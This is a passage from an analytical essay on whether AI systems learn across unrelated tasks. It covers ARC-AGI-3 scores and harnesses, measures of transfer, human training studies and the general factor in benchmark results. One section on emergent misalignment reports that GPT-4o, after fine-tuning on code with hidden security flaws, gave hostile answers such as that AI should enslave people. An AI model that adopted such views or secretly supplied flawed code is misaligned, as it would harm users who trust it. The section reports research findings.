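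GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games rose as it was given more help. It scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with better memory. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% with a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past events in the game and use it to plan. They reran the games on which Sol scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so some of the game scores do not come from a first attempt.

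The rise to 38.3% came from letting Sol keep its earlier reasoning. Most of the further rise came from the second attempts and from a method that people devised. That method is arguably ordinary teaching too, since a schoolteacher might tell a pupil to write down a hypothesis and test it. It would count as such if the same harness, unchanged, also helped the model learn bookkeeping or chemistry, but if it helped only with grid games, the engineers would have done part of the learning for the model.

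The memory settings also affect the measured gap between machines and people. In July, Sol scored about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on the same games when it used these settings. The gap was more than three times as large under the official harness.

The standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can tell which of its discoveries are worth writing down, a skill that matters to anyone who hands work over at the end of a shift. It is also easier to inspect, because outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. Publishing both scores with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does, is probably the best solution. Neither harness tests lasting memory, because a player never has to return to a game a month later.

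### Whether a high score is evidence of versatility

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to the runs with the adapter, because otherwise the standard score would be much higher than 62.7%. The median excludes people who couldn't finish the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Zeng and colleagues had built a similar method into their harness in July. By September, Astra was working this way without being instructed to by its harness.

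This is strong evidence that Astra can learn some unfamiliar tasks quickly, but weaker evidence that it is efficient in a broader sense. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 a game. The price of computation falls quickly, so the difference in cost may not matter for long, but a person still learns these games with far less energy.

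Whether the result is evidence of versatility depends partly on how well narrow systems can do. On the grid puzzles, they can do fairly well:

- Faisal reports that a model with 76 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 after its developers trained it from scratch. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%.
- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that took an hour and a half to train. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.
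- Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and simply searches for short rules that fit the examples.

Nobody could teach any of these systems to process insurance claims, so a middling score on the puzzles is poor evidence of breadth. A very high score is better evidence, but not conclusive. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's purpose-built system scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%.

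The games seem harder to beat with a narrow system, though preparation still helps. A small network that learned which actions would change the screen won a 2025 preview competition on a few early games, scoring 12.58%. That is far more than the leading language models scored at the launch in March, although the games were different. Tufa Labs won the main competition with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules in files. Frieder's team didn't train it on the test games but did train one version on records of earlier play.

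Some of this preparation would be useless outside these games. ARC Prize describes one prize-winning agent from June with a built-in preference for clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. But Tufa Labs, another winner in that round, found that hand-made tools hurt its agent and that most of its gains came from using better underlying models and letting them see images. These agents also run on general language models, so they are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. On current evidence, a score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to get without a strong general model, while a score in the 70s may depend heavily on preparation for the games.

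The results also give a reason to doubt that a system that can learn one kind of unfamiliar task can learn another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% and 7.8%. The same organisation designed both benchmarks around the same core knowledge, and both use coloured grids. Discarded memory probably explains part of the difference, since ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't require the solver to remember earlier moves. Even so, anyone who judged these models' general learning ability by their ARC-AGI-2 scores would have badly overestimated it.

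The games also leave out the ordinary teaching that the versatility criterion allows, even though most people learn a job largely by being told and corrected. Someone who is slow to work out a game alone might learn quickly from a good supervisor, or the reverse. A tester could adapt ARC-AGI-3 by giving some players a one-sentence explanation after the second level, such as "guards only see in straight lines", and counting how many fewer actions they need. If the explanation saved people 20 actions and a machine only two, the machine would be worse at learning from teaching than its ordinary score suggests.

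### ARC Prize's position and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but does not claim it is general AI, because the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals.

In April, however, when models were failing, the foundation wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It is consistent to treat a low score as proof that general AI is absent without treating a high score as proof that it has arrived. If general AI must be able to learn anything a person can, failing at one kind of game that people can learn is enough to disqualify a system, while success leaves all the other kinds untested. But some of the failure in April may have come from a harness that made models forget their own reasoning, which weakens the foundation's claim.

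According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. This may be a good way to find out what the strongest models still can't do, but it moves away from versatility, since plenty of people can learn a wide range of jobs without ever having an idea that is new to the world. The human baseline will therefore matter even more than it did for the games, because a machine that fails a task only two people in ten can do is in the same position as most people.

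ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, so each new benchmark concentrates on tasks that machines do badly. A low score on ARC-AGI-4 would show that a gap remains, but not how much of the human range it covers. To measure that, a tester would have to choose unfamiliar tasks without first checking which ones machines fail.

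## Transfer between unrelated tasks

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on the learning or performance of another. Measuring it requires comparing the same learner with and without the earlier task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. These scores alone can't show whether its skill at the puzzles transferred, because Sol might have done even worse at the games if it had never seen a grid puzzle.

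Nobody can run this comparison on a single person, because the same person can't both learn chess and not learn it. Psychologists instead compare groups, ideally formed at random. The comparison is easier with machines, because a developer can copy a system, train only one of the copies on the earlier task, and then teach both the later task.

### Measures of transfer

Suppose a developer teaches bookkeeping to one of two identical copies of a machine. Both copies then learn to schedule deliveries, and a tester regularly checks what share of their schedules is acceptable:

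| Practice schedules completed | Copy without bookkeeping | Copy with bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 60% |
| 150 | 85% | 70% |
| 200 (no further improvement) | 90% | 75% |

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes several standard measures, including these:

- The head start is the difference before any practice at the new task. Bookkeeping gives the machine a head start of 20 percentage points.
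- Practice saved is the difference in how much practice each copy needs to reach a chosen level. If that level is 70%, bookkeeping costs the machine 50 extra practice schedules.
- The difference in final level is what remains once both copies have stopped improving. Bookkeeping lowers the final level by 15 points.

So bookkeeping gives the machine a head start but lowers its final level. Perhaps the machine already knows how to lay out a table but keeps treating deliveries like ledger entries. Whether bookkeeping saves practice depends on the level the tester picks, and it does save some if that level is 50%. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that comparing methods from just one viewpoint can bias the result.

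Real experiments produce such disagreements too. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares runs in which a program learned one Atari game with help from another. Without help, the program took 435 rounds of training to reach a chosen score. One run with help took 357 rounds and collected 1.56 times as much total reward as the run without help. Another took only 319 rounds but collected 1.36 times as much. Neither began with an advantage over the run without help.

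A tester must also decide whether to count the practice used in earlier training. If learning bookkeeping took 300 practice tasks and saved 40 on one later job, it added 260 tasks to the machine's total. Saving 40 on each of ten later jobs would instead have cut the total by 100. As with pretraining, it seems reasonable to ignore the earlier training when it is part of the machine's general education.

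Researchers in continual learning, which studies machines that learn a series of tasks, measure transfer in both directions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, give these definitions for a series of T tasks:

Forward transfer = average of R(i−1, i) − b(i), over tasks 2 to T

Backward transfer = average of R(T, i) − R(i, i), over tasks 1 to T−1

Here R(j, i) is the learner's accuracy on task i after it has learned tasks 1 to j, and b(i) is an untrained network's accuracy on task i. Forward transfer is therefore the learner's average head start on new tasks. Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on earlier tasks between learning them and the end of the series. If a machine scores 80% at bookkeeping just after learning it and 65% after learning nine more jobs, its backward transfer for bookkeeping is −15 points.

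Large negative backward transfer is severe forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's examples, an ordinary network's backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes it was −40 points, so training longer on each task made the network forget earlier tasks more. Their method, which stores some old examples and avoids changes that would make the network worse at them, scored +5 with one pass and −2 with five.

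*Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robot tasks, defines "forward transfer" differently. It takes the learner's average success rate while practising a task, subtracts the average for a learner that started from scratch, and divides by the largest possible gain. A machine that begins a task at the level of an untrained one but then learns it faster scores zero by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition and above zero by this one.

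Dividing by the possible gain can also distort an average. If earlier learning raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.5 on one task, the score is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or +0.17. If it lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.8 on another, the score is −0.1 ÷ 0.1, or −1. The gain and the loss are the same size, but the average score is about −0.42. For this reason, *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) notes that forward transfer and the average success rate may rank methods differently.

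### Whether tasks that transfer can be unrelated

Even with an agreed measure, there is a problem with the word "unrelated". A critic can argue as follows:

1. Practice at task A improves a learner's performance at task B.
2. The learner must therefore have picked up something in A that is useful in B.
3. A and B have that thing in common, so they are related.

By this reasoning, transfer between unrelated tasks is impossible, and "unrelated" just means "no transfer". Whenever an experiment finds transfer, the critic can always find a shared element afterwards, because any two tasks have something in common, as chess and bookkeeping both require sitting still and following rules.

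This may be partly why education researchers disagree so much about transfer. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some think evidence of transfer is very hard to find, others think transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look, and others doubt that the concept is workable.

One option is to describe how two tasks differ instead of calling them "unrelated". *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), by the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, does this with nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner transfers: the kind of skill, how performance should change, and what the learner has to remember. The other six concern the context: the subject, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the medium.

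For example, suppose a nursing student learns in class to double-check every drug dose on paper. If she does so the next day in the college's practice ward, only the place and the medium have changed much. If two years later she double-checks the figures in her brother's tax return on his phone, all six parts of the context have changed. Both cases show transfer of the same habit, but the tax return is much stronger evidence that she can apply it widely.

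This makes claims about transfer more precise but doesn't provide a single scale, so nobody can say whether a change of subject is a bigger step than a delay of two years. Barnett and Ceci accept this limit and regard a single estimate of the size of far transfer (transfer between tasks with little in common) as misguided.

Machine learning offers measures that look more objective, such as ARC Prize's rule of rejecting a game if one short program could solve both it and an existing game. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) maps the abilities required by more than 300 training environments and finds that healthcare and website navigation need similar ones, mainly deduction and inference. The survey argues that transfer depends on these shared demands and not on the names of the fields. That is plausible, but the map does not measure transfer. Measuring it would require training a system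 on healthcare and checking whether it got better at using websites.

Other researchers measure transfer directly, by training a model on each kind of task and testing it on all the others. The results are useful, but using them to define relatedness would concede the critic's point. They also show why a single similarity score cannot predict transfer. The score is the same in both directions, but learning task A may help with task B and not the reverse.

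The best solution is probably to judge relatedness before the experiment. People who don't know the results could rate how similar each pair of tasks is, and the tester would publish the ratings before training began. "Unrelated" would then no longer mean "no transfer", because the results could show that the ratings were wrong. A critic who attributes transfer to a shared element should also have to name that element in advance. If the critic says that bookkeeping helps with scheduling only because both use spreadsheets, the tester can train a third copy of the machine on spreadsheets alone. The critic is right if that copy improves just as much at scheduling.

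### Practising one skill to improve another

The idea of shared elements comes from the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth. Many teachers of their time believed that schoolwork trained general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They had people practise marking certain words on printed pages, such as every word containing both "e" and "s". Before and after the practice, they tested the same people on other targets, such as words with different letters and misspelled words.

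After one person practised marking verbs for about 250 minutes, his time fell by 30% and his errors fell from 22 to 11. When he marked other parts of speech, his time fell by only about 4%, from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and his errors rose from 15 to 50. Eight people who took three of the tests twice without any practice in between got 5% to 14% faster, so some of the small gains after training probably came from having taken the test before.

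These experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. The main one had five trained people, and the pages varied in difficulty. The tests also measured only how well people did when they began a new task, not how quickly they then learned it. Someone who had practised on verbs might have learned to mark prepositions in half the usual time, and these results would not show it.

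Much larger studies have since reached a similar conclusion. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people. The participants had trained their working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds), played video games, or learned chess or music. The effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.30 would raise a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

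| Training | Tested on | Compared with all control groups | Compared with active control groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Working memory | Reasoning, language and other abilities | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Chess | Mental and school abilities | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Music | Mental and school abilities | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Action video games | Mental abilities | 0.08 | 0.10 |

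An active control group does some other demanding activity, which helps rule out the possibility that people improve because they expect to. Most of the far transfer disappears in that comparison. Sala and colleagues also corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With both precautions, memory training improved other memory tasks by 0.19 and everything else by 0.01. The effect of action video games fell to about zero.

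*Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis of 41 samples by Sala and Gobet, found that even among memory tasks, the gain was proportional to the similarity between the training and the test.

Sala and colleagues go too far in concluding that the failure of trained skills to generalise is "an invariant of human cognition". Only three of the chess studies had active control groups, so the true effect could easily be as large as 0.2. The music result is also disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, reanalysed their data and found a significant effect. It objects that Sala and Gobet removed near-transfer results from the music groups but not from the control groups. By Barnett and Ceci's argument, the experiments on chess, music and video games are also too different to combine into one average.

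The conclusion also covers only one kind of learning. *Cognitive Training*, a paper by Gobet and Sala, defines its subject as demanding activities meant to improve general mental ability. That excludes most teaching, which aims to pass on a particular subject or trade. Arithmetic lessons might help a child become a bookkeeper even if chess lessons did nothing for her arithmetic.

### What a year of school does

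Ordinary schooling has better evidence of wide effects. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of school. The studies dealt with this in three ways:

- Some compared people who had similar scores as children but then spent different numbers of years in education. Each extra year was worth about 1.2 IQ points.
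- Others used changes in the law. When Norway added two years of compulsory school, for example, districts made the change at different times, so researchers could compare similar young men with more and less schooling. These studies give an average of about 2.1 points a year.
- Others compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who were almost the same age but a year apart in school. The estimate here is about 5.2 points.

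The largest estimate is the least relevant to adults, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that followed the children into adulthood. In these studies, scores also rose more on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). The smallest estimate may be too high. A child's test score is an imperfect measure of ability, so those who stay in education may already have been more able than classmates with the same score. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds that allowing for this reduces the apparent benefit of higher education.

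The estimate from changes in the law seems the most trustworthy. It is a modest gain of two IQ points, or about 0.14 of a standard deviation, for a year of full-time teaching. We cannot multiply this by 12 to get the effect of a full education, because nobody has established that gains from successive years add together.

School does seem to improve abilities that memory training did not. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling raised scores for working memory, knowledge and reasoning about new problems among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

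School might do this by raising a general ability or by improving many specific ones. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined 1,091 Scots who took ten cognitive tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at about 11. The best-fitting statistical model linked education directly to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, and not to a general ability underlying them all. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between people with more and less education may explain some of these links. But if the model is right, education improves specific, widely useful skills more than it improves a general ability.

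### What this implies for the versatility criterion

Most of the evidence suggests that learning one skill, such as chess, doesn't make people better at an unrelated one, such as bookkeeping. This kind of transfer is therefore unlikely to explain why people are versatile. A test that required a machine to get better at bookkeeping by playing chess would set a standard that people don't meet.

A machine could meet the versatility criterion even if none of the tasks it learned helped it learn the others. A nurse who retrains as an electrician may get little help from nursing, but she still counts as versatile if the course takes her no longer than it takes others.

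Some transfer must occur, though, because ordinary teaching is short. Maya needed only 40 practice claims because she could already read the manual, add up the costs and understand a correction. Almost every job uses these skills, so they are the shared elements a critic would point to. Human breadth may depend largely on a few skills that nearly all human tasks use and on whatever people are born with.

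The tasks in a test of versatility can share what an ordinary education covers, but they should have little else in common, so that learning one doesn't amount to learning another. A tester can check this by teaching some human trainees job A before job B and seeing whether they learn B faster than trainees who start with B. If they don't, A and B can reasonably count as separate tasks.

### From Gato to single-subject training

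In 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It had learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recorded examples of each. That was impressive breadth for one network, but not evidence of transfer, because a network could learn that many tasks without any of them helping with the others. DeepMind also compared how well versions of Gato with and without earlier training learned a few held-out tasks. Earlier training helped with some of these, but not with an Atari boxing game.

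More recent experiments mostly take an open model, one anyone can download, and train it further on a single subject. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other areas. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions by each method:

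| Average score | Before training | After imitating a stronger model's solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0* |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

*The paper prints 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

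Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved mathematics scores, but imitation more than halved the scores on the other tasks. Testing only mathematics would have missed most of this difference. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning under reinforcement learning came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. A base model has had little or no training in answering questions, so it may have learned to give answers in the required form more than it learned to plan.

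The "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues propose can also mislead, because it divides the relative gain in other subjects by the relative gain in mathematics. One model that imitated shorter solutions barely improved at mathematics, so its index for other reasoning was +741.5. The model trained by reinforcement learning got only +79.6, although it was better at both mathematics and other reasoning.

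Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on one of six subjects at a time, using 3,000 examples per subject. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only after training on the same task. The pattern was similar in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

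The researchers suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any further training helped bring that knowledge out. If so, much of what looks like transfer is better use of what the models already knew, rather than learning carried from one subject to another. Similarly, a person who speaks better French after a confidence course is using French they already knew. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred what the models had seen instead of varying it.

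*When Domains Interact* (February 2026) supports the same pattern. It reports that training on puzzles brought a model to about 30% on a puzzle test, while training on other subjects brought little or no improvement. It also reports that the order of training matters. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained only on science.

Training a model on one game can make it worse at another. *Gym-V* (2026) describes training a model on one game and testing it on four. Most of the gains were on the game it had trained on. Training on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, lowered the score at 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles, by 2.7. The researchers think training can teach a default strategy that suits one game but is wrong for another. With single-step visual puzzles, training on broad categories improved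 performance on other categories, while training on narrow ones could reduce it.

The most encouraging result for versatility comes from *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), in which researchers trained an open model on 363 long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning. The model got better at SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, although the training contained no solutions in code. The paper suggests that the model learned to manage long tasks by keeping track of its goals and checking whether its actions had worked.

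Those habits would be useful in almost any job, but the researchers acknowledge that their role in the improvement is still a hypothesis. The model may instead have got better at using files and tools. One could test this by training another copy on short office tasks with the same files and tools. The explanation would be much more convincing if the copy trained on long tasks improved at software and the copy trained on short tasks did not.

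*ROSS* (2026) reports that further mathematics training improved a model's scores on all the study's coding and instruction-following tests. The gains were even larger when the model imitated all its own successful solutions. The harm that Huan and colleagues found may therefore come from imitating another model rather than from imitation itself, although the two experiments used different models. Training on code lowered one mathematics competition score by 1.77 points and raised two others by 1.61 and 2.70.

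These models transfer more than the people in the chess and memory studies seem to, but mainly to subjects their earlier training had probably covered. The results are therefore weak evidence about transfer to a trade that is new to the model. They also give no reason to expect that skill in mathematics will transfer to work that depends on judgement.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on one task can also spread harmful behavior to unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave people, to some questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

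A control copy trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one trained on flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the model was giving flawed code to users who had not asked for it and did not know about the flaws.

Few people would have rated a coding exercise and a question about the future of humanity as closely related beforehand, though a critic can say that the tasks shared an element, since hidden flaws and hostile advice both harm the user. The case shows that human ratings of relatedness can miss connections that affect a machine's behavior. It also gives a reason to retest a machine on its old work whenever it learns a new job, because a tester who checks only the new skill could miss a change in how the machine treats customers.

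### Why frontier products lack a control

All of these experiments compare a model with an otherwise identical copy that lacked the extra training. Outsiders have no such copy of a product like GPT-6 Astra. To learn whether its mathematical training made it better at law, they would need an Astra trained in the same way but without the mathematics. Only OpenAI could build one, and it would have to repeat a very expensive training run.

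Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a poor test of transfer. Suppose a new version gains ten points in mathematics and eight in law. Learning mathematics may have helped it with law, but the developer may also have added legal training or used a larger network. Developers of frontier products don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart or rule out that the data included the test questions. A product's wide range of skills therefore doesn't prove that it transfers learning between fields, because it may have learned those skills separately.

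Open models solve only part of this problem. Researchers can train two copies differently, but many developers release a model without its pretraining data, so Cheng and colleagues could only suspect that their models had seen less logic than mathematics. A cleaner experiment would pretrain small models from scratch on known text, with and without a particular subject. But the BabyLM results suggest that such models may be too weak to learn from instructions.

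If a developer lets customers train a model further, outsiders can compare the model before and after that training. Betley and colleagues did this with GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They could measure how training on flawed code changed the model, but they could not tell which parts of its original training had made it so easy to change.

Testers can also run a simpler test without access to the model's training. They start two sessions with the same product, teach an invented task A in one, and give the other an equally long text with no useful lesson. Then they teach an invented task B in both and compare how many corrections the model needs. The second session serves as the untrained twin. Repeating this with many pairs of tasks, and with people in the same two conditions, would show whether a lesson in one task helps the machine with another as much as it helps a person. The test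 would not measure transfer during pretraining, but if pretraining counts as part of the machine's starting state, transfer between lessons matters more for the criterion.

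## Whether breadth is a single quantity

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even though learning one task rarely helps much with an unrelated one. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, which is not the same as versatility, and AI researchers have found a similar pattern in language models. If a single quantity accounted for all of a machine's abilities, a tester could measure it with a few tests and skip the rest.

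### Two meanings of "general"

A system is general in the ordinary sense if it succeeds at many different tasks. A group of systems has a general factor if their scores on different tests rise and fall together. Here are two invented groups of four systems, with the percentage of work that each system does acceptably:

| Group | System | Translation | Bookkeeping | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
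| First | A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| First | B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| First | C | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| First | D | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Second | E | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Second | F | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| Second | G | 88 | 92 | 88 |
| Second | H | 88 | 88 | 92 |

In the first group, every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, so a system's translation score determines its other two scores, but even D fails at most of the work. In the second group, every correlation is 0, so there is no general factor, but all four systems are good at everything. An employer who wanted a versatile machine would choose from the second group.

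A general factor also describes a group, so nobody can find one by testing a single system. The versatility criterion is about what one machine can learn and do, whether or not other machines exist.

### Spearman's factor and Thomson's objection

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one quantity, which he called g, lay behind them. Psychologists often estimate it by principal component analysis, which works like this:

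1. They rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is a measure of how much scores differ.)
2. They find the weights that make the weighted total of a person's scores vary as much as possible from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. This total is the first component.
3. They divide its variance by the number of tests, which gives the share of all the variation that the first component accounts for.

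In the earlier example of vocabulary, history, shapes and mazes, the first component weights the four tests almost equally and accounts for 56% of the variation. The second contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial ones and accounts for 26%. If the four tests were unrelated, each component would account for 25%. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, so its general factor usually accounts for a smaller share of the total variation than the first component does.

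Psychologists mostly accept the statistical pattern but disagree about its cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes both sides. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g predicts success at school and work. Both findings support the view that g is a real quantity.

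Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without any general ability. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for about 55% of the variation, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it. On this view, g is a summary, like a student's average mark, which can predict next year's results very well without causing them.

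The same dispute has come up about machines. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all, just as a more expensive hotel chain may have both better beds and better breakfasts without one causing the other.

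Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half the variation. A weak second component distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were relatively good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding. A better test would check whether scores on an unusual task that no developer had prepared for correlate with scores on other tasks.

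### The general factor in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, after removing near-copies from an initial 3,862 models on a public leaderboard. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

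Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. All 12 used text, and none measured spatial ability. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. Machines can also answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so random error weakens the correlations less.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise a model has acquired from its training. Krakauer describes them as concluding that it is achievement. Correlations can't settle which it is. A pupil who had memorised the textbooks for every subject would get high marks throughout, and so would one who worked everything out for herself, but only the second would be likely to cope with a subject that had no textbook.

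Later studies have found factors of similar strength. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one that accounts for almost 70%, but finds up to three components larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

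### Why the correlations are inflated

Models have improved at almost everything from year to year, and this alone can produce a strong general factor. Suppose models released in 2020 average 20% on both a law test and a chess test, and models released in 2025 average 80% on both. Within each year, the scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the law and chess scores are uncorrelated. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from the two years, the correlation between the scores is 0.9. Height and vocabulary correlate in the same way among pupils aged 5 to 16, because both increase with age.

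Krakauer measured this effect in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation before he removed the steady improvement over time and 77% afterward, so the factor was noticeably weaker but most of it remained.

Shared training data can have a similar effect, since a developer who collects more of the web gets more law, medicine and chess at once. Model size matters too. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found a strong general factor closely tied to model size, measured by the number of adjustable values. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results from the same leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was apparently a stand-in for size, and it disappeared in a statistical model that treated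 size separately.

These two results are compatible. If larger models do better at nearly everything, a researcher can describe this as a general ability that grows with size or as the effect of size on many abilities. We can't tell from either description whether the next task will follow the pattern.

Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so a thousand entries represent far fewer than a thousand independent cases. After controlling for the general factor, they also found that some of the training associated with better instruction-following was associated with worse scores on a test of informal reasoning. A single number would hide this possible trade-off.

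### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing, so only 22 models had scores on all four benchmarks used in the comparison below. These four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
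|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. But Krakauer thinks the decline started earlier. He suggests that until about March 2024 developers all took the same approach, making larger models and training them on more text, and that they began to specialise in the April to September period.

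The fall to 64% is very weak evidence, because it rests on four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relation between the four tests, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance more often. Krakauer acknowledges that this period has too few models for a statistical test.

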